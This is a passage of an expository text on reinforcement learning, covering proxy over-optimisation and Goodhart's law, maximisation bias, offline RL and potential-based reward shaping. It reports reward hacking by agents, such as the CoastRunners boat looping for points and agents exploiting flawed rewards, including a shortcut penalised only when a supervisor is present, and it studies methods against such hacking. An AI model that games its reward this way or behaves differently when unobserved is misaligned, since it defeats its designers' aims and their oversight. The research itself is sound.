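The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner's quality and error therefore each average about 1.77, even though the error across all 100 answers averages zero.

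If the two have different spreads, the larger one accounts for more of the score. For normal distributions with mean zero,

E[Q | S = s] = s × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

where σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the score has a variance of 10, and quality accounts for only a tenth of it. The winner's score then averages about 7.9 and its quality about 0.8. A worse grader has produced a score more than twice as high for an answer less than half as good. With a perfect grader, both figures would be 2.51.

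Choosing the highest-scoring answer still raises true quality on average, though by less than it raises the score. The fraction in the formula is positive and does not depend on the score, so a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the winner's average quality from 1.77 to 2.72 when the error has a standard deviation of 1, and from 0.79 to 1.22 when it has a standard deviation of 3.

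Anyone who knows the two spreads can correct the winner's score, but the correction can change which answer wins only when some scores are noisier than others. An answer that scores 3 from a grader with an error of 3 has an expected quality of 0.3, so it is a worse choice than an answer that scores 1 from a grader with an error of 1, which has an expected quality of 0.5. Taking the highest raw score favours whatever the graders measure badly. A similar bias affects Q-learning, which repeatedly takes the highest of several noisy value estimates.

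Reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities instead of choosing from a list, but the two are closely comparable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that optimising a language model's answers against a reward model behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. In their analysis, the gain in true reward is capped by both the amount of optimisation and the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once the number of comparisons is the tighter limit, more optimisation cannot raise the cap.

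### What makes the true reward fall

The best-of-100 result depends on large errors being very rare. If quality and error are both standard normal, an answer that scores 10 most likely has a quality of 5 and an error of 5. A quality of 0 and an error of 10 is about 72 billion times less likely.

Now suppose that the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If that probability falls as 1/x², an error near 10 is only eight times rarer than an error near 5, while a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a quality of 0. Almost every very high score therefore comes from an answer of ordinary quality with a very large error.

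Suppose a grader is perfect except that one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality, sets off a fault that adds a huge random bonus. An answer with a bonus beats every answer without one. If several answers have bonuses, the sizes of the bonuses decide the winner and quality hardly matters. The table shows the winner's average quality with this grader and the two earlier ones.

| Answers to choose from | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Normal error, standard deviation 3 | Rare huge errors |
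|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.22 | 0.00 |

The grader with rare faults is the best of the three for choosing among 100 answers and the worst for choosing among 10,000. A designer who tested all three only on small batches would pick the worst one for a large search.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines how optimising the measure affects the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

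If the error is independent of quality, the highest-scoring answer is never worse, on average, than one picked at random, because improving an answer never lowers its chance of winning. With heavy-tailed errors, the true reward can fall from its peak back to where it started, but it can fall further only if the errors depend on what the policy does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) accordingly formalises the law without assuming independence.

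One such error grows as a policy leaves the range of the training data. Suppose the true quality of an answer is 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. Added detail improves the answer up to 200 words and then makes it worse. A designer who fits a straight line to answers spread evenly between 0 and 100 words gets a score of about 3L + 0.17. Within that range, the score is off by at most about 0.17. At 200 words, it is 6.17 for an answer with a quality of 4. At 500 words, it is 15.17 for an answer with a quality of −5, while an empty answer has a quality of 0.

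More data of the same kind would not help, because the line already fits short answers well. The error becomes large only when training pushes the policy towards long answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same risk for language models, where a policy that drifts too far from its starting model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

The true reward can also fall because the proxy omits something that competes for the same resources. Suppose a household robot has ten hours a day and spends one cooking, one looking after the dog, and eight idle. The true reward is ln c + ln d, where c and d are the hours spent on cooking and on the dog, but the proxy is just ln c.

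At first, training fills the idle hours with cooking. When the robot cooks for nine hours and still spends one on the dog, its true reward has risen from 0 to 2.20. Any further cooking has to come out of the dog's hour. With six minutes left for the dog, the true reward is back to about zero, and with 36 seconds left it is −2.30. As the dog's time approaches zero, the true reward falls without limit while the proxy continues to rise.

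Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising a proxy which omits some relevant features can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions, as Karwowski and colleagues summarise the result. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) places the danger at the point where resources are used optimally and no slack is left to protect whatever the proxy omits.

### How a boundary forces the rewards apart

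The robot's true reward began to fall when the robot ran out of idle hours. Karwowski and colleagues found a geometric version of this explanation that applies to any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

A policy's occupancy measure is its list of discounted visit counts. If we treat these counts as coordinates, each policy is a point, and together the points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The return is the dot product of visits and rewards, so each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. The angle between two such directions measures how much the reward functions disagree, and when it is zero, they rank all policies identically.

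Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, every direction is available, so training moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return rises too. When training reaches a face, it cannot go any further in the proxy's direction, so it follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return.

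The cleaning robot's triangle of policies shows the turn. The true reward is still 3 for the kitchen, 2 for the bedroom and 0 for the attic. Suppose the proxy swaps the first two values, giving 2 for the kitchen and 3 for the bedroom. The angle between the two reward functions is then about 38°. Training starts with the three rooms equally likely.

| Point on the path | Kitchen | Bedroom | Attic | Proxy return | True return |
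|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Edge of the triangle | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Corner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

On the first stretch, the robot cuts its days in the attic, which both reward functions rate lowest. At the edge, where the attic's share reaches zero, the robot can raise the proxy return only by swapping kitchen days for bedroom days, a change the proxy wrongly rewards. The true return then falls because training has already made the improvements on which the two reward functions agree. The proxy contains no noise, and its error is the same throughout.

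In larger problems, training may meet many faces. The true return can keep rising after some of the turns, but each turn risks making it fall. The proxy return gained per unit of distance shrinks from one stretch to the next, so the path bends further and further from the proxy's original direction. A fall therefore becomes more likely as optimisation continues, and is less likely when the angle between the reward functions is small. Skalse and colleagues proved that some change of policy raises an imperfect proxy's return and lowers the true return. The geometry helps explain when training is likely to make such a change.

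### When to stop

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer does not know the true reward but is confident that its direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Let φ be the angle between the next stretch of training and the proxy's direction. The angle between that stretch and the true reward's direction could then be as large as θ + φ. Training stops if this sum exceeds 90°, because the true return might fall if it continued.

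The stretch is therefore safe only while cos φ is at least sin θ. The proxy return gained per unit of distance equals cos φ times the length of the proxy reward vector, so the designer can check the condition without knowing the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)] / ‖μᵢ₊₁ − μᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖

Here μᵢ is the occupancy measure of πᵢ, and R_proxy excludes any part of the reward that changing the policy cannot affect. In the triangle, φ is zero on the first stretch and about 71° on the second. Adding the 38° between the two reward functions gives 109°, so the robot stops at the edge, with a true return of 2.4 instead of 2.

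The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have given the robot 2.6 instead of 3. The rule also considers only policies on the path that training takes, so it misses the best policy in the example, cleaning the kitchen every day. Karwowski and colleagues derive a second method that searches all policies for the one with the best worst-case return.

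"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true return and then lowers it. The tests used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes, with up to 512 states. Each test environment had two random reward functions, one of which served as the true reward, and blending the two in different proportions produced ten proxies. Optimisation pressure then increased in steps, from nearly random behaviour to behaviour nearly optimal for the proxy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

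In the other four-fifths, optimising the flawed proxy as far as possible gave at least as much true return as stopping earlier. The rewards were random, so neither fraction is an estimate of how often a reward written by an engineer would fail. But the experiment shows that the fall in true return occurs in many kinds of environment, even when nobody designs the proxy to cause it.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues concluded that the method is best suited to cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

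The rule would be harder to use in a large system. The designer would have to estimate occupancy measures from sampled behaviour, which can be slow and noisy. The designer would also need to choose a value for θ, perhaps using expert judgements of the true reward on a sample of behaviour. Training stops too early if θ is too large, and if θ is too small, the true return can fall as far as it would without the rule.

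## Errors in value estimates compared with errors in rewards

A reinforcement learning agent receives rewards and uses them to estimate values. If an action's reward or estimated value is too high, the agent will tend to choose that action. Further experience usually reduces errors in the value estimates, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward, which carry over into the estimates.

### The maximisation bias

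Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, moves its estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ max Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The maximum runs over all actions a. Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate carries independent noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise averages zero for each action, but the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. At a discount rate of 0.9, an action leading to this state gets a target that is 1.39 too high on average. The error then passes to the preceding state, where noisy estimates can add to it.

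This can reverse the agent's direction in the corridor with a reward of 10 at the exit. Suppose each square has ten equally good ways to step forward, and every estimate has the same noise as before.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of a step forward | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Average estimate | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10 |

The estimates for square 4 correctly average 10, because the episode ends at the exit and no later estimate enters the update. But the highest of them averages 11.54, so the target for square 3 is 0.9 × 11.54, or about 10.4. The estimates end up rising with distance from the exit, so an agent that followed them would walk away from the exit.

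Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many failures of Q-learning to this effect. In their analysis, the noise comes from neural networks and similar methods, which generalise across states and so get each value slightly wrong. They model the noise as uniform between −ε and ε. The largest of n such draws lies, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up the range, which is at

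c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If all n actions are equally good, one update overestimates the value by γc on average. The bias is smaller when the actions differ, and it disappears when the best action is so much better than the others that noise cannot make another action look best. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and a small one in games, where few moves are good.

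Thrun and Schwartz also worked out when the bias ruins a policy. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the values must rise along the path to it. If every update adds the full bias c, the estimate one step further back is γ(1 + c), which exceeds 1 when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). In the corridor, the bias is 0.154 of the goal reward, so the values fall toward the goal instead when γ is above about 0.87. Even if every later estimate on the path is right, a 60-step path with five actions per state requires ε to be below 0.00943, less than a hundredth of the goal reward. In a simulated robot task where no true value could exceed 1, they often saw one type of network overestimate values by 10 or more.

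### Separating the choice from the estimate

The bias arises because the same noisy numbers determine both which action looks best and how good it looks. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt separates the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, X and Y, and learns each from different experience. To update X, it finds the action a* that X rates highest in the next state, but takes the value of a* from Y:

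Q_X(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q_X(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ_Y(Sₜ₊₁, a*) − Q_X(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

At each step, a random choice decides which table to update, and the roles swap when it is Y's turn.

In the example with ten worthless actions, the action with the highest estimate in X is probably overestimated there, but its noise in Y is independent and averages zero, so using Y's estimate removes the bias. When the actions differ in value, the method underestimates the highest value instead. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with standard normal noise. The higher of two estimates in a single table averages 1.20. The better action has the higher estimate in X only 76% of the time, so Y's estimate for the action selected using X averages 0.76.

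Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on roulette, where the agent could walk away or place one of 170 one-dollar bets, each losing about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's value estimate for every bet was above $22 under one step-size schedule and above $9 under another. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster.

The remedy is less reliable with neural networks. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN, the common deep-learning version, as only a partial fix. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that approximation errors can leave double Q-learning stuck with estimates that do not lead to the best policy.

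### What experience corrects

Suppose the corridor agent estimates that being in the side room is worth 12, when its true value is 5. Heading for the exit from square 1 is worth 7.29, so the agent enters the room, where it gets the experience it needs to correct the estimate. Each step there brings a reward of 0.5 and, with a step size of 0.5, changes the estimate V by 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.9V − V). The first step lowers V to 11.65, and after 20 steps it is 7.51. Entering the room then looks worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.51, or 7.26, which is less than 7.29, so the next time the agent starts from square 1, it heads for the exit.

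Now suppose the estimate starts at the correct value of 5, but a faulty sensor makes the room give a reward of 1 per step instead of 0.5. Whenever the agent explores the room, the same update raises the estimate toward 10. Eventually the agent prefers the room to the exit, even when it starts from square 2. Its estimates are now accurate forecasts of the reward it will receive. An agent that kept its old estimate would still have gone to the exit.

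The update never compares the reward with what the designer wanted. Once the estimates have converged, the temporal-difference errors average zero whether the reward is right or wrong, so they don't reveal the faulty sensor. Correcting the fault requires information from outside the learning loop, such as a designer's observation that the agent is sitting in the room.

Value errors are not guaranteed to be corrected either. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this correction "corrective feedback" and show where it fails. In a task with only one step, trying an action reveals its value directly. In a longer task, the agent sees one reward and takes the rest of the target from its value estimate for the next state. If that estimate is wrong, visiting the earlier state more often does not correct the earlier state's value.

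Kumar, Gupta and Levine give the example of a tree of seven states, in which every attempt starts at the root and ends at one of four leaves, where the rewards are. The agent visits the root most often and each leaf least often, so it keeps updating the root towards leaf estimates that it has barely corrected. If the value function also generalises between similar states, these updates can spoil estimates that were already right. They proved that, in some environments, Q-learning with this kind of generalisation needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the depth of the task. Their algorithm gives more weight to experience whose targets are probably accurate. On robot manipulation tasks, it reached a final success rate 50% higher than SAC, a standard algorithm. This kind of reweighting could not have helped with the faulty sensor, because the sensor gave the same wrong reading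 on every visit to the room.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Value errors also go uncorrected when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions out. Engineers use this approach, known as offline reinforcement learning, where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions about actions that may not appear in the data.

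Suppose a dataset shows that one action is worth 1, and a network has to estimate the values of nine others missing from the dataset. If all nine are truly worth 0 and the estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds the recorded action's value about 79% of the time. An agent that could try the overestimated action would soon discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't, and its updates carry the error back to earlier states. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) identified this error as a key source of instability and reduced it by restricting which actions the updates could use.

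Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making the estimates deliberately pessimistic. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual squared error. The penalty is proportional to the average estimate for actions the policy would choose, minus the average estimate for actions in the data. With a table of estimates and a fixed policy, each update gives

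Q(s, a) = target − λ[π(a | s)/π_data(a | s) − 1]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and π_data is the frequency of each action in the data. Suppose the policy chooses equally between two actions, but one of them makes up 90% of the data. The estimate for the rare action falls by 4λ, and the estimate for the common one rises by about 0.44λ. The policy's average estimate therefore falls by about 1.78λ. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that, if the penalty is strong enough, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value, although estimates for individual actions still can.

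The experiments in "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" show how much offline errors can matter. When trained on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot hopping expertly, SAC scored 0.7, while imitating the recordings scored 109. On a mixture of random and expert hopping, CQL scored 110.5 and the best earlier method scored 11.1.

Newer methods have overtaken CQL. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) reimplemented earlier algorithms and compared ten of them under the same limits on tuning. None did well on all nine datasets. The strongest overall were ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, and IQL, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their own unified algorithm because its performance did not justify its complexity.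 In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), CQL scores 47.0 on a simulated running task, against 67.8 for the new method.

Conservatism is still the usual approach, and researchers continue to develop it, for example in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its main drawback is that the penalty does not always distinguish bad actions from good ones that are under-represented in the data, as *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

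*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this drawback with two slot machines. The data covers only one machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently conservative agent plays that machine forever. The paper's agent trains on many simulated worlds consistent with the data, so it learns to try the other machine briefly after deployment and to keep playing it if it pays better. It can then correct mistaken estimates by acting and seeing the results, which it could not do during offline training.

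Ni and colleagues limit overestimation during training without a penalty by using long simulated runs, often of 64 to 512 steps, so that predicted rewards make up most of each target. At a discount rate of 0.99, a value estimate 512 steps ahead is multiplied by less than 0.01. Their method roughly matched the leading conservative algorithms across 33 datasets and beat the best previous results on seven. It was strongest on low-quality data.

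Errors in the reward can also have different effects in offline learning. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline algorithms on rewards that were all zero, random or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often performed well, and some even beat policies trained on the true reward. Pessimism encourages the agent to stay in situations that the data covers. In many datasets, recordings stop soon after a failure, so staying within the data also means avoiding failure. The way people collected the data therefore compensates for the wrong reward, and Li and colleagues caution that data with an unfavourable bias could lead to bad behaviour even with the right reward.

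### Using old estimates to screen new rewards

Training normally uses rewards to correct estimates, never the other way round. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, a paper in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, let an agent's existing estimates decide which new experience it learns from. The agent keeps a learned model of the reward as well as a value function. When it meets a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, it runs a check:

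1. It trains one copy of itself on its stored experience and another on the same experience plus the new item.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states, by default for 30 steps in the simpler environments.
3. It scores each run by adding up the predicted rewards and the discounted value estimate for the final step.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

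Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because the policy changes only once the value function assigns a higher value to the new behaviour, and by then the new behaviour also gets higher scores.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method, MCVL, in four small grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, each with a flaw in the reward.

| Environment | Flaw |
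|---|---|
| Box Moving | The agent should move a box up, but can earn +5 repeatedly while moving it down |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for delivering a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Keeping a robot arm in one small region for 15 steps gives +50 |
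| Ant | Hitting the ground hard at speed triggers a false sensor bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front end low triggers a false sensor bonus |

The standard algorithms learned to hack the reward. In all seven environments, MCVL performed about as well on the true reward as an agent trained on it. Opryshko and colleagues also examined a penalty on changes in visits, of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. In ten runs of Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength ever ranked the best policy above both the safe starting policy and the hacking policy.

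MCVL needs initial data free of hacking, because otherwise the reward model learns the flaw too. For the grid environments, this data came from versions without the flaw. For the robots, random movements were enough, since they rarely trigger the false bonuses. Without any initial training, MCVL did no better in Box Moving than the algorithm it was meant to protect.

The clean data accounts for much of the success. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler agent without the screening, using the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training as the reward. This agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. The screening made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where the simpler agent's performance collapsed. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the environment that tracked which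 tomatoes were really wet.

The method also cannot reject flawed behaviour that its estimates already rate highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model had learned from the initial data that boosts are good, the screening would allow this behaviour. The checks also made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

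Their analysis shows how differently the two kinds of error affect the score. Suppose the predicted rewards differ from the true ones by at most ε_R, and the value estimates from the true values by at most ε_Q. If the simulated runs are accurate, a score based on n steps is off by at most

[(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

With 30 steps and a discount rate of 0.95, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. As the number of steps grows, the weight on value errors shrinks towards zero and the weight on reward errors rises towards 20.

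## Rewarding progress towards a goal

An agent that receives a reward only for finishing its task has nothing to learn from until it finishes by chance. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms this way on tasks such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. In runs where the agent happened to reach the goal, it soon learned the best policy, but in many others it never reached the goal during training. Every failed attempt had the same return, so the agent couldn't learn which attempts had come closer to succeeding.

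Designers therefore use reward shaping, such as adding a reward for moving the gripper closer to the button. Closeness is only a means to pressing the button, so under Van Roy's distinction it belongs in the value function. A shaped reward combines rewards for the means and the end, so an agent can sometimes get more total reward by repeating the means than by reaching the end.

### A bicycle and a boat

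In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their explanation that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

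On each lap, the bicycle moved towards the goal for half the circle and away from it for the other half, and only the movement towards the goal affected the reward. Suppose the reward was one point per metre gained. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres would then earn 60 points a lap, while riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 points once. After 17 laps, the circling agent would have more points, and it could keep earning them.

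Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Every step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than the reward for reaching the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

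The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

### Paying out the corridor's values

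The corridor's values rise from 7.29 to 8.1, 9 and 10 as the agent nears the exit, so a designer might use them to reward progress. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 10 for reaching the exit and adds, on every step, a reward equal to the value of the square where the agent ends up. The exit has a value of 0.

Leaving square 4 earns 10 and ends the episode. Staying there earns 10 on every step, for a discounted return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so the agent never leaves. An agent that starts on square 1 does best by walking to square 4 and staying there, which gives a return of 97.2, compared with 31.59 if it leaves as soon as it reaches square 4.

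All four values are correct. Square 4 has a value of 10 because a prize of 10 comes next, but the designer gives the agent that 10 as a reward before it collects the prize, and gives it again for every step the agent delays collecting it.

Rewarding movement instead of position stops the agent from standing still, but it can make the agent loop, as the bicycle did. If each forward step earns a bonus of 3 and backward steps earn nothing, leaving from square 4 is worth 13, while stepping back to square 3 and forward again forever is worth about 14.2. With a bonus of 1, leaving is worth 11 and shuttling only about 4.7, so the agent leaves. But if the discount rate rises to 0.99, shuttling for a bonus of 1 is worth 49.7, and the agent keeps shuttling. A designer therefore has to choose the size of the bonus based on the prize and the discount rate.

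### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that needs no such tuning to keep the best policy the same. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains extra reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it if it returns. Whatever Φ is, the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward.

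The proof, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives in a short form, adds up the shaping rewards along a path. Over three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, they come to

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ²[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(S₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(S₂) and the third subtracts it. Only γ³Φ(S₃) − Φ(S₀) is left. After T steps, the total is

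γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(S₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their order.

Shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. The advantage, Q minus V, does not change.

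In Klassen's row of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a forward step a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step −1 − 3 = −4. Stepping forward and then back now gives a total reward of −2, just as it would without shaping.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that, with discounting, steps in a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and an agent stands still ten squares away. At a discount rate of 0.9, it earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, for a discounted return of 10. But an agent that walks straight to the goal collects the same total in shaping rewards and also gets the prize.

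Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may then make a suboptimal policy look best. A designer who does know the environment has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a particular environment. The new reward only has to give the highest value to the same actions as the old one. In the corridor, the forward bonus of 1 does this at a discount rate of 0.9 but not at 0.99, whereas potential-based shaping does it at both.

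DeepMind (2020) correctly presents the boat race as a case of shaping that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. But Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping, which adds to a task reward, from replacing the task reward, and OpenAI's agent received no separate reward for finishing. If OpenAI had only made the points for targets potential-based, every policy would have had the same return, so the designers would still have had to write a reward for winning the race.

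### When episodes end

In tasks that end, the cancellation also requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step adds the potential of the new state and the next step subtracts it, but no step follows the last one to subtract the terminal state's potential.

Suppose square 4 also adjoins a pit that ends the episode with no prize, and the designer gives the pit a potential of 12 because it is close to the exit. The exit has a potential of 0. Before subtracting square 4's potential, which is the same for both moves, falling into the pit earns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and leaving by the exit earns 10, so the agent jumps into the pit.

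Engineers can easily break this condition by accident. They often limit the length of training episodes, and an attempt that runs out of time can end in a state with any potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves terminal potentials as they are, which gives up the guarantee of an identical policy but may speed up learning.

### Using the optimal value as the potential

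The theorem allows any potential, but some teach the agent much more than others. The most informative choice is the optimal value function itself. If Φ = V, where V and Q belong to the optimal policy, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[R + γV(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

The first equality holds because Q(s, a) is by definition the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The shaped reward is therefore the optimal advantage. In the corridor it comes to:

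| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −0.729 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Step back | – | −1.539 | −1.71 | −1.9 |

For example, stepping from square 3 to square 4 earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and leaving from square 4 earns the prize of 10 minus the square's potential of 10, also 0. Staying on square 4 earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. When the designer used the same four values directly as rewards, staying on square 4 earned 10 a step and was the agent's best option.

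With this potential, the agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) describes earlier work that used this to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers used a value function from simulation and trained with a discount rate of zero, but had to raise the rate when the value function was too inaccurate.

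A designer who already had the optimal value function would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of it. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues used in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal gets roughly 0.8 squares closer per step, so the value of a state d squares from the goal is roughly −d/0.8. The estimate is crude, but its errors cannot change which policy is best.

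### Advice that enters as value

Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about how to win into the agent's initial value estimates instead of its reward. Potential-based shaping adds such knowledge to the reward, but Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for Q-learning and related methods, this has the same effect on learning as putting it in the initial estimates.

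He compares two agents that go through the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards and starts with estimates that are higher by the potential, Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose that, up to some point, both agents have changed their estimates by the same amounts, so that the second agent's estimates are still higher by exactly Φ(s). The next temporal-difference errors are then

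First agent: R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Second agent: R + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

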